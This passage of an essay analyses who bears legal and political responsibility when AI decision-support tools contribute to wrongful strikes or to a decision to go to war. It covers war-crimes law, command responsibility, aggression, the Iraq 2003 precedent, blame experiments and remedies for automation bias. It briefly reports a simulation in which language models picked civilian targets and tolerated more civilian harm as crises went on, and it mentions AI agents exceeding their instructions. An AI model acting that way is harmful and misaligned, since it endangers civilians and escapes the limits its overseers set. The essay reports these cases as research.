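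A defence lawyer would argue that every strike is a separate attack, and that the accused aimed each one at a man he believed to be a fighter. This is probably a good defence for the analyst, who saw the names one at a time, but a weaker one for the colonel, who adopted the whole list and could estimate how many civilians were on it. Even then, a judge might hold that expecting errors is different from directing attacks at civilians.

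Harm to the baker's family falls under a separate test, because whoever ordered a strike on a home at night presumably expected a family to be there. In a war between states, the Rome Statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The mistake about the baker still helps the defence a little, since a court would weigh the advantage the attackers expected, even though they gained none. But nobody was mistaken about the children, so a prosecutor might find knowledge easier to prove on this charge, and then have to argue about what "clearly excessive" means.

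### Honest mistakes

Under article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person only if it negates the mental element of the crime. The mistake doesn't have to be reasonable. Heller (2023), a law professor, imagines a soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he mistakes it for an enemy tank, and another who kills a child because he mistakes the child's stuffed animal for a grenade. Heller argues that neither soldier has committed a war crime, even if his belief was grossly negligent.

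Armies reason the same way. In 2016, US Central Command announced that it had disciplined 16 people for the 2015 strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. It said the attack was not a war crime because nobody involved had known the building was a hospital.

People who act on somebody else's bad information have an even better defence. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on whether to investigate. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that charging senior leaders would be inappropriate because another agency had misinformed them. The same reasoning could protect most people who act on a decision-support tool's advice.

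The analyst differs from these people in being aware that he may be wrong. Heller's soldier is sure that he sees a tank, but the analyst thinks it only 90% likely that the baker is a fighter. His doubt is irrelevant if the crime requires knowledge, because suspecting that a man may be a civilian isn't knowing that he is one. But it is decisive if recklessness is enough, because he can't use his mistake to deny that he saw the risk. Heller makes a similar point about autonomous weapons, whose operators could hardly plead ignorance if they kept using a weapon that they knew had acted unpredictably before.

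An analyst might also suspect that the file would show that the target was a baker, and leave it closed to avoid finding out. Many national courts would treat him as if he had known, but it is less clear that the ICC would.

### Orders and recommendations

Soldiers have long defended themselves by saying they followed orders, much as they might now say they followed a computer's recommendation. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried Nazi leaders after the Second World War, did not accept orders as a defence, although judges could reduce a sentence because of them. Article 33 of the Rome Statute is slightly more lenient, and relieves a defendant of responsibility if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

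A tool's recommendation isn't an order of "a Government or of a superior", so article 33 gives no defence to someone who only followed the software. The colonel's instruction to review each name in 20 seconds is an order, and the analyst might have a defence for following it because an order to work quickly is not manifestly unlawful in the way that an order to shoot prisoners is. He would need this defence only if the prosecutor had already proved intent and knowledge, which is the hardest part of the case.

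An analyst who blames a machine has a weaker excuse than one who blames a general, because the general could have punished the analyst for refusing and a court can also try the general. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 decision in a Canadian civil case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal rejected the argument.

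### Command responsibility

The law appears much stricter for military commanders than for civilian superiors. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is criminally responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or "should have known" about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so carelessness can be enough. For civilian superiors, a prosecutor has to show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them.

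But article 28 applies only if the colonel's forces committed a crime. If the analyst lacked the necessary intent and knowledge, there was no crime for the colonel to prevent or punish. The tool's mistake can't take the place of the analyst's crime because, as Heller records, nearly all scholars agree that a machine can't be a subordinate in this sense. The one rule under which a careless commander can be liable therefore depends on a much stricter rule about the person below him. A colonel who spreads a decision over many people, each of whom knows too little to be guilty, may escape liability under article 28 even if he didn't plan to.

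Prosecutors have less trouble when there was a crime but nobody can tell who committed it. In the case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that a court need not identify the perpetrators by name if it finds that they belonged to a group under the commander's control. If one of thirty analysts knowingly approved a civilian as a target, the colonel could be liable even if the log didn't record which analyst did it.

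A prosecutor could also drop article 28 and charge the colonel for his own acts, such as ordering the attacks. The ordinary requirements of intent and knowledge would then apply, and the best evidence would be the error rate he accepted for the whole list.

Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts* (*AI and Ethics*), find that the doctrine of command responsibility has a robust theoretical foundation, and conclude that significant concerns about applying it in practice should not rule it out entirely. They also argue that the ethical debate should make more use of empirical evidence. Such evidence could help a court judge what counts as reasonable supervision. For instance, if experiments show that people with a few seconds to decide hardly ever catch a tool's errors, a commander who gives subordinates a few seconds can't easily claim to have controlled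 them properly.

According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australian commanders must already answer for AI-derived target recommendations they did not develop, and in a coalition the targeting standard may be an ally's. The ally might accept an error rate that Australian law does not. The Australian commander would still answer to Australia, and she would need to know the rate to object to it.

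### Bo's reply to Heller

Heller's 2023 article uses the law on mistakes to defend autonomous weapons against the objection that nobody can be convicted when they kill the wrong people. He answers that the same is true when human soldiers make an honest mistake, or when the wind carries a bomb into a village. He argues that this would count against the weapons only if they made such mistakes more often than soldiers do.

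Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, objects to comparing humans with autonomous weapon systems (AWS), because armies mostly combine people with machines instead of replacing one with the other. Bo's main examples are two decision-support tools, the Gospel and Lavender. With these, it is often impossible to separate a human error from a machine error. Somebody labelled the baker's data, somebody tested the software, the colonel set the time limit and the analyst pressed the button. Bo cites the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik's term "forced error" for a person's mistake that earlier choices in the system made inevitable.

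Bo also fears that courts may "misplace responsibility on operators" of targeting systems, and cites Elish's work on aviation accidents. The analyst would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

Bo wants lawyers to rethink what counts as the criminal act, the guilty mind and the cause, rather than accept the gap as a fact of war. She expects the law to move from direct intent towards knowledge and risk, and from acts towards omissions, such as a failure to supervise. The move towards omissions suits autonomous weapons better than advisory tools. Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) discusses an operator who fails to stop a weapon from attacking a bus full of civilians, and whether it matters if he missed the risk or saw it and carried on. The analyst, by contrast, acts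 when he approves a name. Bo's prediction fits the colonel better than the analyst, because the colonel failed to set up a proper review.

In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller accepts that lawyers must examine how people and machines work together, and that Lavender and the Gospel are a cause for concern. But he insists that whether such tools make targeting better or worse is an empirical question. Automation bias does harm only when the advice is inaccurate, and when the advice is accurate, the danger is that people will ignore it. He concludes that we want humans in the loop only if we can't trust the machine.

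This is too simple for a tool that is right nine times out of ten. Suppose a list of 1,000 names includes 100 civilians, and careful reviewers catch half of them but also wrongly reject 5% of the 900 fighters. The review spares 50 civilians and lets 45 fighters go. Whether that is worth doing depends on how well the reviewers can tell a right name from a wrong one, which can't be worked out from the tool's accuracy. A check of the target's sex would catch hardly any of the 100 civilians, so Heller could fairly say that the analyst added almost nothing, but that would be a reason to give the analyst more time.

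Heller thinks that the involvement of "many hands" may make a conviction easier, since only one of them needs to have known that the weapon could go wrong. In his example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The officer who activated it didn't know it could make this mistake, but the programmer did, and Heller says that a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. This would be hard at the ICC, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute requires that a person who assists a crime do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a programmer who delivers flawed software to meet a deadline has no such purpose.

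According to Bo, nobody had been prosecuted by May 2025 for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or an AI-enabled targeting system. Lawyers can therefore only predict how courts will treat the analyst or the colonel.

### To blame but not guilty

On most views of blame, the analyst did something seriously wrong. He knew why he should look further and could have done so, but he approved a killing based on the list's average accuracy. Still, he is probably not guilty of a war crime. The threshold for that is high for good reasons. A conviction can mean decades in prison, and soldiers who expected prison for honest errors would have a strong reason to hide them. Military law can deal with some conduct that falls short of a war crime through charges such as dereliction of duty.

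People make a mistake when they treat the threshold for criminal liability as the only one. "It was not a war crime" may be a correct legal finding, but a minister can easily use it to suggest that nobody did anything wrong. The law professor Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan, whom Bo quotes, describe how people reach that conclusion after a strike even without AI. The officer who estimated the civilian deaths feels the commander pushed for a low number, the commander believes he relied on good information, and everyone blames a flaw in the intelligence. If they had used a decision-support tool, they could blame that too.

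### What should a user now foresee?

If courts do move towards judging risk, it will matter which errors a user could have expected, and there is some public evidence of the errors language models make. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted for countries in conflict and chose what to attack. All three chose civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7% and 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian objects per simulation, and Gemini 0.90. A measure of the civilian harm the models would tolerate rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

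These numbers don't apply to any tool in use today. Drinkall tested general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced, and does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The models also acted without a human approving each choice. The results are still useful for showing what kinds of error to look for. A model may propose a target that no one may lawfully attack, it may accept more civilian deaths as a crisis goes on, and one model may do this nearly four times as often as another. Drinkall concludes that whoever selects a model also chooses how much legal and moral risk to accept.

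How much such findings matter in court depends on the legal test. They are most relevant to article 57, because an officer who knows that models sometimes propose civilian targets has something specific to verify. For recklessness, a prosecutor would have to show that the officer was aware of the danger, which a paper he never read can't prove. Article 28 covers what a commander should have known about crimes by his forces, but not what he should have known about errors in his software.

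Liability is harder to avoid in civil law. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions make further harm of that kind foreseeable to anyone who deploys one. A deployer who could foresee the general kind of harm can't defend himself by saying that the particular failure was unpredictable. By that standard, the analyst and the colonel would both lose, because a wrong name was the kind of error they had been told to expect. Few families in the baker's position can bring such a claim, because governments are often immune from lawsuits over what their forces do in combat.

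An army's own records, such as test results, rejected recommendations and reports of earlier mistakes, would be stronger evidence than any benchmark because they can show what information a particular commander had. A first mistake may surprise everyone, but after Minab, an American commander who bombs a building based on an old database entry will find it hard to argue that he could not have foreseen the mistake.

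## Who answers for a decision to go to war that drew on a machine's advice?

A state that starts a war because of a false forecast has probably broken international law, whether a person or a machine made the forecast. The main exception is an honest mistake that a reasonable government could have made. Leaders are much harder to punish. No international court has convicted anyone of starting a war since the trials that followed the Second World War. Leaders can still be held to account politically, but some have blamed bad advice in the past, with some success.

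### The ban on force and the right of self-defence

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the use of force and threats to use it. Article 51 makes an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a state that relies on it must report to the Security Council immediately. A state may also join a war to defend another country that is under attack and asks for help.

On the strictest reading of the law, a state may not use force before it is attacked. The imaginary cabinet that had 72 hours to decide therefore could not lawfully bomb its neighbour's airfields, even if the forecast were certain. Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and trace the idea to 1837, when British forces destroyed the Caroline, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that Britain would have to show a need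 for self-defence that left "no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The cabinet would struggle to show that, because it had up to three days to deliberate and could have tried a public warning.

Newer versions of the test give forecasts more weight. In 2017 Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, set out factors for judging whether an attack is imminent, mainly with terrorist groups in mind. They included how probable the attack was and whether there would be another chance to stop it. A government with a decision-support tool could quote a figure for the probability. But an early forecast can weaken the case for force. If Rhombus Power's models did predict the invasion of Ukraine four months ahead, a government with that forecast would have had four months for diplomacy and building defences, and little excuse for striking at once.

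Governments don't always make clear which argument they rely on. Two weeks into the campaign against Iran, Kreuder (2026) wrote in *Dodging Blame* that the United States had not been transparent about its reasons and that its claim to be striking pre-emptively was discredited. If a government won't say what it expected to happen, nobody can judge whether a forecast justified the war.

### When the forecast was wrong

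Suppose the cabinet's lawyers accept the argument that an attack is imminent, the air force bombs the airfields, and the neighbour's army was only on exercise. Even though a contractor wrote the software, the decision counts as the state's own act because its ministers made it. It is harder to say whether a factual mistake makes the act unlawful.

In the policy report that Erskine prepared, Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House legal adviser, describes three ways AI could lead a state to use force in error: developers may have trained a system badly, an adversary may have poisoned its data, or two countries' systems may interact in ways that nobody intended. Deeks concludes that such an error will probably be an internationally wrongful act unless the state made an honest and objectively reasonable mistake or has another recognised excuse. She adds that the law on this is still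 young.

She is right to be tentative. In 2003 the International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, ruled on American attacks on Iranian oil platforms. It called the requirement that self-defence be necessary "strict and objective", which could mean that a state acting on a forecast does so at its own risk. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI strengthens a trend towards judging states by the effects of their actions, because opaque systems make it hard to establish what anyone intended or knew.

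Governments have generally been more lenient about mistakes, perhaps because they expect to make mistakes of their own. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States argued that the crew had acted in self-defence against an aircraft they believed was attacking, and several other governments seemed to accept that such a mistake might not be unlawful. The United States later agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability.

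The cabinet's mistake was honest if the ministers believed the forecast. Whether it was reasonable depends on what a careful government would have done with the same evidence and time. The captain of the Vincennes had only minutes, but the ministers had time to ask how often the tool raised false alarms, read the embassy's cable and telephone the neighbour's president. If they did all this and the evidence still pointed to an attack, they could fairly argue that the mistake was reasonable. That argument would be weak if they relied on the figure of 0.8 alone, or if the ministry had bought the tool years earlier and never tested it properly. They would probably also have to prove that they had been careful, which could mean showing a rival how their warning system works.

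The other recognised excuses hardly apply when a machine only gives advice. States can plead *force majeure*, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible to obey the law. If an adversary hacked an armed unmanned submarine and made it fire, the state that owned it could at least try this argument. But a false forecast, even one that an adversary planted, doesn't make it impossible to hold back from attacking an airfield. Human approval therefore matters more here than in the law on war crimes, because a state whose ministers approved the strike can't claim that events were beyond its control.

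An ally that joins the war also answers for its own decision. It may know even less than the cabinet if it received only a partner's assessment that an attack was 80% likely. A reasonable government would want more evidence than that before sending its own aircraft.

A state that has acted wrongfully must make full reparation, but whether it does depends largely on power. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war, a UN commission paid out $52.4 billion from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, finishing in 2022. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua, but the United States never paid reparations.

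### The crime of aggression

A leader can also be personally guilty of starting an unlawful war. Members of the International Criminal Court adopted article 8 bis of the Rome Statute in Kampala in 2010, as a contributor to ICC Forum recounts. The article makes it a crime to plan, prepare, start or carry out an act of aggression that, by its character, gravity and scale, is a manifest violation of the UN Charter. Only someone "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" a state's political or military action can commit this crime.

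Only people who direct the state can be guilty of aggression. This excludes the people a government could most easily blame, such as the junior analyst who clicked "confirm", the contractor who labelled the old border incidents and the pilot who dropped the bombs. Several ministers could be guilty together if each had enough control over the decision. The prosecutor doesn't need to find a guilty subordinate first, as they would to prove command responsibility for war crimes.

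The prime minister's most obvious defence would be a mistake of fact. A prosecutor has to prove that she was aware of the facts that made the strike inconsistent with the Charter. If she sincerely believed that the neighbour's bombers would arrive on Thursday, she was not aware of the most important fact, that no attack was coming. As with war crimes, her belief doesn't have to be reasonable, so a credulous leader may be safer from conviction than a sceptical one. She could therefore be innocent even though the same strike put her state in the wrong, because a careful government would not have made the mistake.

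The defence is weaker if she understood the forecast. A prime minister who bombs a neighbouring country because of an alarm she knows is right 15% of the time can hardly say she thought an attack was coming. Although her lawyer could argue that she did not know the alarm was false, self-defence also has to be necessary, and she would know whether there had been time for a warning and whether she had given one. A false forecast does not excuse her for ignoring alternatives she knew about. Believing that the law allowed a strike on a 15% risk would not help her either, because a mistake about the law is rarely a defence.

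The word "manifest" would probably protect her better, because it excludes cases on which lawyers reasonably disagree, such as striking before an expected attack. A single night's raid on airfields may also be too small to count as manifest. A full invasion based on a forecast of what the neighbour might do in five years would be much harder to defend.

Few leaders are likely to be tried for aggression at the International Criminal Court, which has been able to hear such cases only since July 2018. Unless the Security Council refers a case, the court can't try the leaders of countries outside its treaty for this crime. Those countries include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Iran, and the first three can veto a referral.

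### Iraq in 2003

Leaders have gone to war on a false assessment made without AI. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The United States, Britain and other countries invaded in March 2003, and inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

American investigators examined the intelligence agencies' advice on Iraq well before they examined how leaders had used it. In July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee reported that most of the agencies' main judgements were either overstated or unsupported by the evidence. A presidential commission found in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly all their judgements about Iraq's weapons, but it had no authority to examine what policymakers did with the intelligence. The Senate committee published its report on leaders' public statements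 only in June 2008, more than three years after President George W. Bush won re-election. It found that the intelligence supported many of their claims about weapons, but not the suggestion that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners.

In Britain, a 2004 review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, criticised the government's public dossier on Iraq for leaving out warnings about the limits of the intelligence. It treated this as a collective failure and blamed no individual. The inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, was harder on the politicians and found that they had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. Chilcot said of the flawed assessments, "They were not challenged, and they should have been."

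George W. Bush and Tony Blair, the British prime minister in 2003, both accepted that the decision to invade Iraq had been theirs, but used the bad intelligence to argue that they deserved less blame for getting it wrong. In December 2005 Bush conceded that much of the intelligence had been wrong and said, "As President, I'm responsible for the decision to go into Iraq." Three years later he called the intelligence failure the biggest regret of his presidency. Blair accepted full responsibility in response to the Chilcot report, but said that the intelligence had been wrong and that he would make the same decision again on the same information. A leader who relied on a faulty machine forecast could make the same argument without claiming that the software had made the decision.

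The excuse worked for a time. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, left in 2004, but Bush, Blair and Australia's prime minister, John Howard, all won their next elections, Blair with a much smaller majority. The excuse worked less well after inquiries showed what questions the leaders could have asked but didn't. No court tried any of them. In 2017 the High Court in London refused to let an Iraqi general prosecute Blair privately, because aggression is not a crime in English law.

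The American assessment of 2002 also recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau was not convinced by the evidence for a revived nuclear programme. Any reader with clearance could find a reason for doubt in that dissent. A decision-support tool that gives a single figure shows no such dissent unless someone designs it to.

### Legislatures, inquiries and voters

Congress authorised the Iraq war by large majorities, but The Washington Post later reported that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the summary of the classified assessment. Legislatures can evidently fail to check advice even when people wrote it in plain English.

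AI makes checking harder even for legislators who try. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Deeks writes that secrecy stops the public from seeing how a government makes national security decisions, and that opaque AI means even the officials making those decisions can't fully understand them. She expects this to hamper oversight by Congress, the courts, government lawyers and inspectors general. A Lawfare review of her book adds that lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a private contractor trained it. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon, according to the university, Deeks said that oversight by Congress and the courts is imperfect and reactive. Reactive oversight is a particular problem in war because a parliament can't undo a strike if it discovers months later that the forecast behind it was false.

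Domestic law may also fail to address the problem. Many constitutions specify who may take a country to war. In *Using Artificial Intelligence in Warfare Creates Constitutional Concerns, Argues Professor*, an interview reposted by Practice Source, Deeks says a state that wants to give machines significant autonomy to start a war must check whether its own law allows it to delegate that decision. A cabinet that uses a tool only for advice does not formally delegate the decision, so it would pass this check even if ministers approved everything the tool recommended.

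Baggiarini (2024) considers the demand for more transparent software misguided. She argues that governing by algorithm conceals things through political and social practices as well as technical ones, because it makes decisions anonymous and fragments them. She concludes that using AI to help decide on the use of force is likely to undermine democratic legitimacy. In the policy report, she asks governments not to put technical transparency ahead of social and political transparency. If the cabinet published its tool's code, voters still wouldn't know who had decided what counted as an attack, or whether the prime minister had made up her mind before she saw the forecast. Pamuk makes a related point about government algorithms in general in *Beyond Transparency*, arguing that the usual ways of explaining them leave citizens in a problematic state of dependence.

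"Misguided" is too strong, since a parliament can't judge a forecast without knowing how often the tool raises false alarms. But the Iraq inquiries support Baggiarini's main point. Their most damaging findings concerned people who left out warnings or failed to ask questions, and technical documents alone would not have revealed those failures.

Investigators might find it easier to test a machine's advice than an official's. If the ministry kept the exact version of the model and the data it used that night, investigators could run it again with the embassy's cable included and see whether the forecast changed. They can't do that with a retired analyst, who now knows the outcome and may falsely remember having had doubts.

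A government that says a human always decides will probably face little resistance from voters to advisory tools until something goes wrong. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries about six military uses of AI. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country, but people made few distinctions among the other uses. The best predictor of support was whether they thought AI in general was beneficial.

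### Do outsiders blame the decider less?

When something goes wrong, blaming a machine helps a leader only if other people accept the excuse. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) tested this in *Hiding Behind Machines* with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. Some could delegate to a person, and others to an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. The participants whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the decider's pay by up to €4, depending on the choice and the result.

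Participants were fairly generous even after bad results. In the machine group, they gave an average of €0.85 to deciders who had relied on their own work and €1.30 to those who had delegated to the algorithm. In the other group, they gave an average of €0.73 to deciders who had relied on their own work and €0.83 to those who had delegated to a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

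The evidence for that comparison is weak. Deciders gained about 44 cents by delegating to a machine and about 10 cents by delegating to a person. Judging by the published averages and significance tests, a gap that size would appear about one time in five even if machines and people made equally good scapegoats. Deciders did not seem to expect an advantage from the machine either, since they delegated to it only slightly more often than to a person, in 56% of cases against 46%. Feier and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which people shifted blame to a human delegate, even one who had no real power.

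A cabinet that consults a tool has not delegated the decision, so an experiment on advice is more relevant than one on delegation. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people chose whether to keep 100 points, worth real money, or to keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Some had first read advice written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged the choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment. Each point spent took three from the chooser.

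The judges spent an average of 5.4 points on punishing people who had been selfish without any advice, and 4.3 on those whose adviser had encouraged it. Bad advice therefore reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether it came from a person or an AI. The judges also considered selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI than if they had followed a person. On this evidence, a leader who says "the system recommended it" escapes no more blame than one who says "my generals recommended it". Leib and colleagues cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred human advisers to algorithms, so some people in charge may already sense this.

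The judges were harshest, at 6.1 points, on people who had acted selfishly against their adviser's recommendation. If the public judges wars the same way, a prime minister has a reason to do whatever her tool recommends, whether or not the advice is good, because following it is safer for her reputation. She would look worse for attacking after a reassuring forecast than for attacking with no forecast, and presumably also worse for holding back after a warning if the neighbour then attacked.

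Leaders might escape more blame than these figures suggest, though. The people in the experiment knew exactly what each choice would do, so the advice could tempt but not mislead them. A leader misled about the facts by a false forecast has a better excuse.

*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans. The more autonomous the machine was, the less people blamed a drone operator for a mistake that killed civilians. This may be fair, because an operator has less control over a more autonomous machine. The result doesn't show whether people blamed nobody instead, or blamed the commander or president who chose to use the machine. A leader who approved a strike after reading a forecast had far more control than such an operator, so the result is weak evidence that people would blame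 her less.

### Would an adversary forgive a machine's error?

The country under attack will also judge the mistake, perhaps within minutes. In the policy report, Deeks warns that adversaries may forgive human error more readily than machine error, so states should hesitate to use systems that are no more accurate than people. She gives no evidence for this in the report, and the experiments on punishment don't suggest that people are harsher when a machine is involved. But a government under attack cares less about who deserves blame than about whether another attack is coming. The attacker can relieve a tired officer of duty after a mistake, but a faulty warning system may still be running and could make the same mistake the next day.

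Adversaries have not readily forgiven human error either. Iran insisted that the USS Vincennes had shot down its airliner deliberately. China rejected the American explanation that the bombing of its embassy in Belgrade was a mistake, and crowds in Beijing threw stones at the American embassy. A state that attacked deliberately would have good reason to call the attack an accident, and a software fault would be an especially convenient excuse because outsiders could not inspect it.

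Blaming the machine would be an even weaker excuse for the cabinet, because its tool only gave advice. When an unmanned submarine fires on its own, the attack at least looks like a machine's error. The neighbour's president would see burning airfields and an order that ministers had approved, so he would have little reason to treat the strike as a computer's mistake.

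## What could keep responsibility with the people who decide?

Most proposed remedies for misplaced responsibility try to correct what leaders believe about machines. There is better evidence for requiring leaders to take certain steps before they act, such as forming their own view first or preparing to defend the decision to someone who will check it. Governments have repeatedly promised to keep humans in charge, but few of these promises are binding, and hardly any concern advice on whether to go to war.

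Erskine wants governments to teach leaders what decision-support tools do, state where responsibility lies, design tools that nobody could mistake for responsible agents, and adopt new duties about when and how to use them.

### Teaching leaders what the tools do

Erskine's first recommendation is to teach political and military leaders that these tools work by statistical inference, lack understanding and judgement, and produce "data-driven guesses". This could help leaders who trust a forecast too much or mistake fluent writing for moral thought.

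Training seems to prevent one kind of error. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, participants who were taught about automation bias were less likely to follow a computer's instruction when their other instruments contradicted it, but no less likely to miss a problem that the computer had failed to flag. A trained cabinet might therefore question a false alarm but still miss an attack that the tool didn't predict.

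The lesson also needs to give a minister facts that remain useful when the tool does well, such as how often it raises false alarms and what its developers counted as an attack. If she is told that the tool's output is only a guess, and then sees it proved right for two years, she will probably stop believing her teachers. Even a good course won't stop a minister from blaming the tool if she wants something to blame.

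### Saying who is responsible

Erskine also asks governments to state explicitly that they remain responsible for going to war. This would be very easy to do, and the 2019 principle on accountability already includes a similar statement about weapons. A clear statement would make it harder for a minister to blame the machine afterwards, though it is less clear that it would make him more careful when deciding.

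In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported an experiment with professional pilots in a flight simulator. Telling the pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference to their performance, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for a flight. But those who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Feeling accountable may not have caused the checking, since conscientious pilots probably feel more accountable and also check more. A later experiment by the same group is stronger evidence that accountability helps, because the researchers assigned what each participant would be accountable for. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less automation bias.

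Accepting blame in writing probably changes little unless people expect to be questioned. A prime minister who knows that a parliamentary committee will ask her next month how she tested a forecast is better placed to resist a bad one than a prime minister who has only signed a statement of principles. What people are asked also matters, because an officer whose superiors count approved targets has a reason to approve them quickly.

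The statement should also name an office or a person, so that the blame doesn't land on the analyst who clicked "confirm".

### Tools that can't pass for colleagues

Erskine's third recommendation is that developers avoid human-like features, build in warnings about a tool's limits, and add cues that remind users of their own part. Erskine finds an accidental example of such a cue in the Super aEgis II, a South Korean robotic gun turret built for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. The turret can identify, track and shoot a target on its own, but the current version requires an operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to fire.

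The warning is meant to protect trespassers, but Erskine likes it because "we" reminds the operator that she is taking part in the decision to kill. But "we" also implies that the gun is taking part, which is the foreign minister's mistake in the imaginary cabinet. An operator could conclude that she and the turret share the responsibility. Erskine suggests a clumsier alternative, "Stop or my human counterpart will decide to shoot!" This correctly assigns the decision to the human, although "counterpart" still makes the machine sound like a colleague. "The operator will decide whether to shoot" would be better, though duller. Erskine cites no test of whether such wording affects what operators do, and someone who hears the same recording every night may soon stop noticing it.

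Removing human-like features may help less than she hopes, because the plain machine that Holbrook and colleagues tested swayed people almost as often as their talking humanoid.

Explaining an AI's recommendations doesn't reliably make people more careful, although explanations are a popular remedy for opacity. In experiments with lay users, reported in Zhang's University of Munich dissertation, common explanations that showed which features of a case led to the recommendation did not effectively reduce overreliance. People were especially prone to rely too much on AI when decisions were difficult and when they had used it repeatedly. Both conditions would apply to a minister who has consulted the same tool for five years and now has to decide on a war.

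A more promising method is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) cites work by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on "cognitive forcing functions", which might require users to decide for themselves first or wait before the AI's suggestion appears. In their 2021 experiment, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did. But participants rated the most effective designs lowest, so ministers who could choose their own interface would probably choose a less effective one.

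A cabinet could use the same method with pen and paper. Each minister would write her own estimate of the chance of an attack, with a reason, on a form before seeing the figure of 0.8. The form could then ask her to choose among several responses, because in the study of restricted choices only people with a single option felt less responsible.

### Duties about when to use a tool

The rules on war set out when a state may fight. Erskine would add "supplementary responsibilities of restraint" about whether, when and how to use a tool in making that judgement. These are meant to create conditions in which people can carry out the duties they already have.

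She leaves the details open, but other contributors to her policy report suggest what the duties could include. Benjamin Zala, who studies nuclear politics, would limit reliance on AI-assisted warning data and give priority to AI uses where a mistake is less likely to start a war, such as calculating evasive manoeuvres during an attack or verifying arms-control agreements. Erskine and Davis warn against reducing the time for checks. Renic proposes virtual-reality exercises that vary the speed of a simulated crisis, to find the speed at which people stop reasoning about ethics or can no longer overrule the system.

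A government could base a rule on the results of Renic's exercises. If they showed, for instance, that ministers stop asking useful questions once they have less than two hours, the rule should allow only reversible steps, such as dispersing aircraft, when a warning leaves them less time than that. This rule would deal with time pressure directly, and it would work whether or not anyone felt responsible.

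Slow review could also be dangerous. Osonde Osoba, who studies AI governance, describes a hypothetical state whose review procedures delay its decisions and so weaken its ability to deter an attack. But a state could reserve the slow procedure for decisions to strike first, because it doesn't need a forecast to know when it is already under attack.

### Experts in the loop

When AI contributes to a decision to use force, Davis wants the core decision-makers to include people with deep knowledge of the subject, such as senior officers and intelligence specialists. She contrasts these "experts in the loop" with technicians, who may understand the software very well but know nothing about the neighbouring country. The experts would learn the basics of AI and be regularly trained and assessed in their own field, so that they keep the skills they need to disagree with a machine.

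Maintaining human expertise addresses automation bias and, over the years, institutional atrophy. The West Point cadets were better than the public at identifying aircraft and were also harder to sway, though there may be reasons for this other than their skill. Experts may also know things that the tool doesn't. For example, if half the conscripts in a neighbouring country's army had gone home for the harvest, it would take someone familiar with that army to see why this mattered.

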